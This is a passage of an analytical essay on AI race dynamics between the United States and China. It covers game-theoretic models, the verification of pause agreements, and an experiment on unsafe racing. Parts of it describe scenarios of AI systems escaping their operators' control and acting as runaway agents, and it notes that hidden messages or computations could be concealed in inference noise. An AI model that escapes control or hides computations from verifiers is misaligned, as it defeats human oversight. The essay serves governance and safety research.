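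A promise with no penalty behind it could help only in the part of that range where *p*ᵣ is above about two thirds, because there the payoffs change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. At *p*ᵣ = 0.7, for example, a developer facing a safe rival gets 51 if it is also safe and averages 45.7 if it is not. But a safe developer facing an unsafe rival gets almost nothing, so it should play safe only if the promise makes it at least 81% sure that the rival will too.

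Some of the developers use a conditional strategy, playing safe in the first round and then copying the rival's last move. This barely helps in a short race. An unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, keeps that lead once both move at the same speed, and takes the whole prize. The conditional player earns about 2 a round on average, compared with 0.6 for a developer that stays safe throughout. Retaliation works better in a very long race, where the regular income matters more than the prize.

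The boundary at 0.33 is somewhat doubtful. Below it, Han and colleagues regard unsafe play as good for society, which means accepting up to a one-in-three chance of disaster. They can do so because a disaster in the basic model takes away the reckless developer's winnings and harms nobody else. That assumption might fit a failed product, but not a system that spreads across borders. They also tested a version in which the disaster hits the safe rival. This change made little difference in short races, because a safe developer that has lost the race has only 0.6 per round left to lose.

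### Copying whoever is ahead

The developers in these populations don't work out their best move. They imitate. From time to time one compares its average payoff with another's, and it adopts the other's strategy with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. At β = 0, the developer might as well toss a coin. At high values, it nearly always copies anyone who is doing better. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a practice that has died out can return.

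Suppose that 50 of 100 developers always play safe, 50 always play unsafe, and each races against all the others, with *p*ᵣ at 0.6. The average payoff is 25.5 for safe developers and 46.0 for unsafe ones. With β = 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one has an 89% chance of copying it, while the unsafe developer has an 11% chance of copying the safe one. With β = 0.01, the safe developer's chance of copying falls to 55%, so unsafe play spreads much more slowly. If *p*ᵣ is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the average payoff for unsafe developers falls to 11.5 and the safe developer's chance of copying is only 20%, so imitation tends to spread safe play instead.

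The payoffs in this calculation already include the average losses from disasters. Real developers see only the results their rivals have had so far and chosen to disclose. If all 50 unsafe developers had been lucky, or had hidden their disasters, their average payoff would appear to be 115. A safe developer would then be almost certain to copy them, even with *p*ᵣ at 0.9. Concealed control failures could therefore encourage unsafe practices elsewhere, and a pledge that made governments more willing to report them would reduce that effect.

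The pattern of connections between players also affects how often they play unsafely. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the players on networks. The results hardly changed on a grid where everyone has four neighbours. Unsafe play became much less common when a few players had very many connections. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could influence a whole field by targeting a small minority of its players.

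The formula is an assumption about behaviour that experiments can test. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) puts people into a version of the race. Experiments can also test whether AI agents copy one another's unsafe conduct.

### Adding a promise

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added promises to the race. Before it starts, two developers can each commit to playing safe, and the agreement holds only if both accept. The population contains five types:

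| Type | Commits? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | Safe if the other commits, otherwise unsafe |
| Punisher | Yes | Same as a complier, but punishes a partner that breaks its word |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Always safe |

Commitments let careful developers play safe only when the other side has agreed to do the same. In the earlier example with *p*ᵣ at 0.6, an open risk-taker can no longer earn 61.0 from a complier, because the complier sees that there is no agreement and plays unsafe too, leaving each with 30.8. Two compliers get 51 each, less the cost of arranging the commitment. Staying out is no longer an advantage, and the remaining threat is the cheat, which signs but plays unsafe and earns 61.0 against a complier.

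Punishment restrains cheats by slowing them down, but it also slows the punisher. In one case that Han and colleagues simulate, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins. In another, punishment reduces both speeds by 1, so the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5.

Open risk-takers dominated when the danger, *p*ᵣ, was low, punishers in the lower part of the middle range, and safe outsiders when it was high. Commitments reduced unsafe play most clearly around *p*ᵣ = 0.6. At 0.75 and 0.9, developers mostly played safe with or without them. When punishers lost more by punishing, unsafe play increased in the middle range and cheats sometimes survived.

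Han and colleagues also ran the model with punishment but no commitments. If punishment set the punisher back only a little and the punished developer a lot, it suppressed risk-taking even at low values of *p*ᵣ, where they think risk-taking is desirable. This is the over-regulation in the paper's title. Letting developers choose whether to commit solved the problem, because only those that had signed could be punished. The case for avoiding over-regulation rests on the same narrow view of disasters as the 0.33 boundary.

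In a second version, an outside institution punishes cheats at no cost to the developers. The results were similar to those with punishment by peers. Commitments again raised safety in the middle range without discouraging risk-taking at low danger, and a weaker penalty had less effect. One clear advantage of the institution is that it removes the temptation for developers to leave punishment to others. With peer punishment, a complier that never punishes still benefits from the deterrence without bearing its cost. Han and colleagues did not count the cost of running the institution.

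It is hard to think of an institution that could slow down either the United States or China. Peer punishment is more realistic and might mean cutting off supplies of chips or materials, which would also hurt the state that did it. The model has a further problem in an emergency, because the victim of a broken restraint pledge has just shut down its own systems and is in a poor position to punish anyone. Other countries could do some of the punishing, which is another reason to bring them into the agreement.

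### When a promise needs no penalty

Penalties matter less if restraint can sustain itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

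If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either would gain by racing. If the risk is high, they can sustain pacing but not permanent racing, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain either. In one example from this middle range, two equal firms each earn 0.40 if they pace together and about 0.34 if they race, measured against their initial rate of profit. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing does a little worse than if it had raced from the start, so neither firm can bring about joint pacing alone, even though both prefer it.

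This middle range resembles a stag hunt, so a promise can help most here. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of racing forever after any breach can sustain the agreement. The threat is believable because racing is the sensible response once both firms expect a race. Enforcing a restraint pledge this way would mean responding to one act of exploitation with a permanent safety race, which both governments would have good reason to regret.

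*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, examines how much trust firms need to stop racing. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, and stopping is irreversible. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. When it is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms very probably stop. A government that wanted a pledge to work would therefore have to persuade its rival that it was capable of stopping, and Bessent's statement that "We can't pause" does not do this.

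*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of AI agreements by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning. By this measure, an agreement that either side could leave quickly may be more stable than one that takes longer to leave, because the other side could also restart quickly and the first defector would gain little.

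### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question whether knowledge is as dangerous as it looks in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete and luck plays a part. A state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

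The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning more.

Public information then has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart take more care, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without much risk of being overtaken, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in decisive races. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once *m* passes about 6. Roussel and colleagues'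 contest formula has the same form, and the uncertainty of 0.1 used with it in the previous section corresponds to an *m* of 10. The safest case in the Emery-Xu model is still the one where states don't know even their own capabilities, which no government can choose.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with Cold War history. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup, but information can also speed up a race. Washington learned from the launch of Sputnik that the Soviet Union was closer to space than it had thought, and President Eisenhower, who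 had not made speed a priority, began to prioritize it. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model, because they were chosen as illustrations and both superpowers had many other reasons for what they did.

A rival would also learn something about the lead from a report of a control failure. If the report showed that the state in trouble was years ahead, it might calm the race. A report that the leader was about to shut down its best systems would intensify it. When *m* is extremely high, the leader's safety level in the model is its lead in capability divided by *e*, and the laggard's is that figure times 1 − *e*. If *e*, the level of enmity, is 0.9 and the lead is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard 0.05. If a shutdown halves the lead, both safety levels halve too. Similarly, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky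 technology races, when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A promise not to overtake would protect safety in both models by preserving the lead during the shutdown.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because some of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. This fits AI better than a race in which only the winner's system is dangerous, since a state can lose control of a system that isn't the world's most advanced.

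### How well the models fit states in an emergency

Some of these models' assumptions fit the United States and China fairly well. There are two main competitors, each is unsure how capable the other is, and many officials believe that the prize for coming first is enormous. Shutting down data centres also slows development. But the assumption that safety always slows development is weaker once a control failure has begun, because a system that doesn't follow its operators' instructions is of little use to them, and repairing it may be the fastest way to make progress.

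A larger gap in the race games of Armstrong and Han is that they don't let a rival exploit a control failure. In both, the developer that causes a disaster has already won. In Han's game, a careful rival gains nothing from that disaster, not even a chance at the prize the winner loses. A real control failure could happen before anyone has won, leaving the rival free to steal the system or pull ahead. These models are therefore of some use for studying how a pledge might affect precautions before a failure, but of almost no use for predicting whether a state would keep the pledge during one.

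The population models are also hard to apply to two governments facing one emergency. Han's results describe what becomes common when many developers race repeatedly over a long period and imitate one another. Two governments are not a population of 100, and they may have no second race to learn from. The imitation rule suits companies and research groups better, since they can watch several competitors and copy their working practices.

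How bad each side considers a disaster also matters. Armstrong's teams value it at 0, the same as losing the race when enmity is 1. A government that thought a catastrophe far worse than losing would take more care than these teams do. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted the harm to society as well as their own lost profits. But counting the harm may not be enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both sides would suffer from a catastrophe and the winner takes nearly everything. Racing is still rational in this model, and even players who count all the harm from a global catastrophe deploy too early.

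Nobody has measured *e*, *m* or *p*ᵣ for AI, and the models' results depend on them. In Han's game, for example, a promise with no penalty is useless at a *p*ᵣ of 0.6 but could work at 0.7, and no government could tell which of the two it faced.

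## Detecting a breach in time

A state in trouble benefits from a rival's promise only if it would learn of a breach while it could still respond. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences notes that Russia has broken arms control agreements, but that American verification and timely responses have helped keep it from gaining a clear military advantage by doing so. Some treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, have no such checks, but a government that fears being overtaken in AI is unlikely to accept a pledge without them.

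The response window is the time a state has to respond to a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the length of this window for two states that agree to pause AI development, and finds that it shrinks even if both comply.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. It measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress each month is

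own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Gan sets δ at 10.6%, so the follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month without any research of its own. At first, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

Suppose the leader halts and the follower doesn't. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn from the leader, and its progress slows towards the speed of its own research. A follower six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch up. If its own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by

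(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. When *u* is 3.9, the multiplier is 2 and the follower needs 12 months.

The 12 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the six-month lead, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then worked backwards to the amount of diffusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a shorter estimate, suggesting that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

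If both states halt but continue to install chips, the gap between them stays fixed. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after 24 months has four times its initial research capacity and the same distance to cover, so it catches up in 5.74 months. The catch-up time falls by about half rather than three quarters because diffusion doesn't speed up with computing power.

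A fixed detection standard therefore fails as the pause goes on. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating are in time if it begins at the start of the pause, but too late if it begins in month 12, because the follower then needs only 8.61 months.

### The price of deterrence

Gan then asks whether both states would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. A state that advances secretly and gets away with it gets 3.2, and the state that keeps waiting gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the honest state finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat ends up with the 1 point from a race. Cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches

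(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) = 32%

As the window shrinks, the monitors have less time to achieve that 32%, so each state has to pay for more intensive monitoring.

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up | Cost to each state of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 points |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 points |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 points |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 points |
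| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 points |

Each state gains 1.5 points more from pausing together than from racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 points at month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.89 months. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but both states would rather race than pay for them.

This is a low standard of protection, since a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that rate to 10%, each state would have to spend about 5.2 points even at the start of the pause, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

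Gan's other cases show how far the date moves when the assumptions change:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
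| The leader expects 55% of control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what both states will pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until the time left in the 36-month pause is shorter than a cheat would need to catch up. In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but catches up in 4.4 months. The two states could begin an agreement at half the normal cost of monitoring, but not at the full cost.

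Gan chose the points and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. Gan also writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control. The results are sensitive to these choices. When Gan replaces the example's fairly mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to restart.

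The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. With Gan's numbers, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out all 36 months, yet the leader still reaches the top of the scale first. Being overtaken is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the cheat could use it to coerce the other state. The finding that a state can keep the same visible lead while losing time to respond is more robust, since it holds in all of Gan's variations that have a window.

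### When only one side stops

In a control failure, State B stops without warning while State A carries on, and the two have not agreed on a start date or sent inspectors. If B leads by six months, by Gan's figures A would take 12 months to catch up, so B could shut down for a few weeks without losing its lead. If the two are level, A moves ahead as soon as B stops. Theft is worse for B than ordinary overtaking, because A can close the whole gap at once by copying and using B's best model.

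B would also find it harder to respond. The penalty for cheating in Gan's game is that the honest state restarts, but B has stopped because it cannot control its system. With Gan's numbers, restarting is worth

3 × (1 − risk of catastrophe in a race) − 0.8

to B, and waiting is worth 0.6. Gan puts the risk at 40%, so restarting is worth 1 and the threat is credible. Above 53%, B does better to wait even though A is cheating, and A knows it. A system that has just escaped its operators' control is a good reason to put the risk that high. B could restart older models that it still trusts, but that would be a weaker response. A pledge for control failures therefore needs a penalty that doesn't depend on B's AI, such as the chips held in another country that Patell and Guest proposed.

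States also need to have detection ready beforehand. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states could verify rules for computing in data centres after five years of serious effort. On whether states could verify agreements on detecting and responding to computational emergencies, they answer "no" today and "maybe" in five years. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

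### Checking for overtaking

Overtaking is the form of exploitation that the verification literature covers best, because AI development needs many specialised chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses them:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
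- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The last three are closest to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. They also designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but an emergency may be over sooner.

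Power meters may be fast enough. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a passive power meter can reveal training hidden in a data centre whose operator claims only to be running finished models for users, if the chips train in step with one another. After a day, the meter detected about six in seven runs that used the best evasion the researchers found, compared with a 32% chance of detection in Gan's example. The evasion also needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. But A would have to let someone install the meters before the emergency, and they only cover data centres that B knows about.

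Hidden data centres are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably detect a site with computing power equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. If a state works to conceal its sites, they cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s each.

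A cheating state might not need more than that. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research achieves as much as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would, and the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. If the leader used the equivalent of a million H100s for research, 1.7% would be 17,000, which is within the range a state might hide.

Counting chips is an alternative to searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour it partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. Counting is easier because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But this works best for new chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips counted worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to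 their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

Progress from better algorithms is even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning AI models' inputs and outputs for signs of forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to cover nearly every cluster to be confident of detecting such research.

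The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so the logic of counting and capping weapons does not apply, and that China, being behind, gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. The first point is only partly right, because inspectors can count chips, although a count does not show what the chips are doing. The second is a good reason not to accept a pledge without checks, but it has less force if China is as likely as the United States to need the pledge's protection.

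### Checking for theft, attack and extortion

Theft may leave little trace, and the best evidence of it would probably come from B's side. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures the traffic entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips for later checking. The device is meant for verifying agreements, but B could also search its records for a large unexplained transfer during the emergency.

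Evidence might also appear later in A's data centres. The scheme by Baker and colleagues aims partly to confirm that a state's declared models came from the training it reports. A stolen model would have no genuine training record, so A would have to forge one or keep the model on undeclared machines. The check might expose the theft months afterwards, long after A had learned what it wanted.

The difficulty with an attack is working out who carried it out. Investigators can compare the intruder's tools, servers and methods with those of known groups, and an intelligence agency may have a source inside the attacker's network, but neither is sure to give an answer within days. A runaway AI system makes attribution harder because it may use the same public tools as human hackers. B could prepare by storing records of its AI agents' actions where the agents cannot alter them. If the records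 show that the agents caused all the damage, they also show that A was not responsible, so an innocent A has good reason to want B to keep them.

State A could hardly prove its innocence by letting inspectors examine its cyber forces, because that would reveal the tools and secret access those forces depend on.

Detecting extortion takes the least technology. B can prove to other countries that it received a demand if both sides record their emergency calls or let a third country listen.

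### When inspection makes a state less safe

Inspecting cyber forces involves an extreme form of the trade-off between proving compliance and staying safe. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that no agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, even though both states would be better off with an agreement.

Their clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes and also protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it still had something to hide, although it had suspended its programmes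 by 1996.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see ships that took years to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how poorly prepared it was. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for similar reasons, as they are not large physical objects and are hard to tell from civilian technology. AI data centres fall in between, because the largest are as conspicuous as a shipyard but the work inside them is mostly civilian and cannot be seen from outside.

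The superpowers worked around the problem in the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed less intrusive inspections. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

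Much recent work on AI verification is an attempt to build an equivalent of that sensor. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes one design. As A's computers work, their hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are digital seals that identify data without revealing it. A later submits the data to a neutral data centre that both states oversee. Computers there check the data against the seals and run the agreed tests, and B sees only the results. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated private checks of this general kind with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Harack concedes that today's commercial technology was not built to withstand the United States or China.

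Such a system must also prevent a state from hiding extra work. Running the same AI model twice can give slightly different numbers because of rounding, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a state could hide secret messages or computations in this noise. Statistical checks can limit the hidden information but not eliminate it, so the paper instead proposes re-running the work and reproducing it exactly. In an emergency, these methods would be more useful for proving a breach afterwards than for giving B an early warning.

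In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies without waiting for new technology. The inspectors would have access to buildings, staff, internal messages, code and records of computer use. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. Choussat and Khoja respond to the objection that inspections would give away secrets by arguing that states can already steal them easily through insiders and cyberattacks.

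If they are right, inspections do less harm than they seem to, but a promise not to steal is also less useful, since B would be unlikely to detect the theft. Their answer is also weaker during a control failure. An inspector in the building at the time could learn which defences the system got past and who is trying to stop it, and a government fighting its own AI system has more to lose if that information leaks than if a training method does.

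Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted it, though a state can infiltrate such a monitor, as happened in Iraq. In a short emergency, A could more simply switch off some of its training clusters. The draft treaty on superintelligence provides for switching off chips when inspectors cannot verify their use, and for continuous checks that they stay off. A meter reading close to zero reveals almost nothing about A's research. A would lose some weeks of work on those clusters, and could still use hidden ones.

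A pledge could also treat the two states differently while the emergency lasts. B has stopped, so the main need is to monitor A, whose defences are intact and which risks less by being watched. The pledge could let B send A's inspectors home without this counting as a breach. Otherwise, A might misread their expulsion, as Washington misread Iraq's obstruction. To stop B from staging a failure just to get rid of inspectors, the pledge would have to require B to keep the power meters on its halted clusters running.

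## Experiments with people in a simulated AI race

A state that sees its rival pull ahead during a shutdown has to decide whether to stay stopped. Formal models assume how it will decide, but researchers can watch what people do in a similar position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to compete in a simplified AI race based on the race game of Han and colleagues.

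### How the race worked

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development (one step forward) and unsafe development (1.5 steps). The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Between rounds, players could see both sides' choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

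Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. These sums were small beside the prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to whoever was ahead at the end. Players who tied shared it. Unsafe play put a winner's money at risk, because the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

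maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe

The winner's maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

Two players who always played safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 61 units each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. In the two riskier groups, both players stood to gain from mutual safety. But a single unsafe round was very tempting, because against an opponent who always played safe it was enough to win the whole prize by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, it was worth about 103 units on average.

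### Higher risk did not make people safer

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them before they collected the data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both groups. A winner who chose unsafe development that often had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the 60% group and about a one-in-two chance in the 90% group.

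A participant's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe play either. The experiment measured this before the race by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

After seeing how people behaved, the researchers added the 10% group, which played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of people in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant.

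The study was not designed to detect a very small difference between the 60% and 90% groups, so greater danger may have had a slight effect. Still, the result weakens the case that a frightening control failure in one country would be enough to make its rival slow down.

### Players tended to match an unsafe opponent

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round of each race. These analyses were exploratory, and patterns found after seeing the data are more likely to have arisen by chance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

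The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the opponent's last move was 0.607 (*p* = 0.002). This means the odds of unsafe play (the chance of playing unsafe divided by the chance of playing safe) were e^0.607, or 1.83, times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent. That would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to 65%, and a 20% chance to 31%.

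But the ratio of 1.83 applies only to players who had just played safe and were at the average position in the race, which is roughly level because one player's lead is the other's deficit. For players at the same position who had just played unsafe, the ratio is 2.74. The ratios differ because the regression includes interaction terms, which let the effect of the opponent's move depend on the player's own last move and on who is ahead.

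The table combines all the coefficients to show how the odds of unsafe play varied with the state of the race. The odds are set at 1 for a player level with the opponent after a round in which both played safe. A gap of one step is the distance a player gains by playing unsafe for two rounds while the opponent plays safe.

| Last round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
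| Both played safe | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Only the opponent played unsafe | 1.98 | 1.83 | 1.70 |
| Only the player played unsafe | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Both played unsafe | 1.84 | 2.26 | 2.77 |

The top row fits the paper's title. After both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe than players who were ahead. The coefficient is −0.296 for each step of lead, which is only just significant (*p* = 0.048) and loses significance when the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. In the second row, falling behind adds very little to the effect of the opponent's move, and in the bottom two rows the leaders were more likely to play unsafe. Falling behind was therefore associated with more unsafe play mainly among people whose opponent had so far played safe.

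The data also cannot show how far one player's move caused the other's. Two reckless people who happen to be paired will both often play unsafe, and each will seem to be copying the other. The preregistered analysis gives some idea of how much this matters, because it allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. There, the coefficient for the opponent's last move falls to 0.282 (odds ratio 1.33) and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). Some matching probably did take place, but the figure of 1.83 may overstate it.

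### A state that stops and watches its rival advance

Suppose State B shuts down its AI systems after a control failure and sees State A moving ahead. B's position resembles the second row of the table, where a player has been careful and the opponent has not. If B's leaders react as these players did, they become more inclined to cut precautions and could restart their systems before their engineers understand what went wrong.

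A could provoke this reaction even by developing AI safely. Safe players in the experiment still moved one step each round, whereas a state that has shut down its data centres does not move at all. If A continues safe development, the gap grows by a full step per round, twice as fast as when an unsafe player raced a safe one. A pledge that only forbade A to speed up would not stop that gap from growing. Players were also less likely to play unsafe after their opponent had played safe, which is a reason for A to make its restraint visible to B.

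The effect could be much larger or smaller in a real emergency. In the experiment, as in Han's basic model, unsafe players risked only their own winnings, and they could avoid even that risk by losing the race. When the maximum risk was high, it therefore made sense to stay half a step behind on purpose. No state can escape a runaway AI system by losing the race. This shared danger might make B's leaders more careful about restarting, or it might make them feel that caution is pointless while A is taking risks.

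Governments also differ from individuals playing for a few pounds. They have advisers, rival ministries and months to reconsider, but they face domestic pressure not to look weak. Even among the participants, the opponent's conduct and the other variables in the regression explained only a small part of the variation in choices.

The players could not communicate or make promises, which is the experiment's most important limitation as evidence about restraint pledges. Fernández Domingos and Han say future experiments should test commitments and coordinated slowdowns, among other things.

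### What promises do in other experiments

Psychologists and economists have tested communication in many simpler social dilemmas, games like the prisoner's dilemma in which individual and shared interests conflict. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 measured effects of letting people communicate in such games. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation* (2011) combined 187 effects of rewards and punishments.

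Both meta-analyses report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals vary). The right-hand column below converts *d* into the share of people without the measure who cooperate less than the average person with it, assuming cooperation follows a bell curve.

| What the experimenters added | *d* | Share who cooperate less |
|---|---|---|
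| Communication of any kind | 1.01 | 84% |
| Face-to-face discussion | 1.21 | 89% |
| Written messages | 0.46 | 68% |
| Punishments | 0.70 | 76% |
| Rewards | 0.51 | 69% |

Talking helps people cooperate, even though they could gain by breaking their word. However, these figures do not isolate the effect of promises, because people in a discussion may also explain the game to one another, come to like one another or find out who seems trustworthy. The figures are also not evidence that talking works better than punishment, because the two meta-analyses drew on different experiments.

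A pledge that two governments publish and then file away is closer to a written message than to a face-to-face discussion, so regular meetings between the officials who would handle an emergency may help more than careful drafting. Balliet found no significant difference between communication before a repeated game and communication during it, which gives some reason to think that emergency calls could help even if the two states had agreed on little beforehand.

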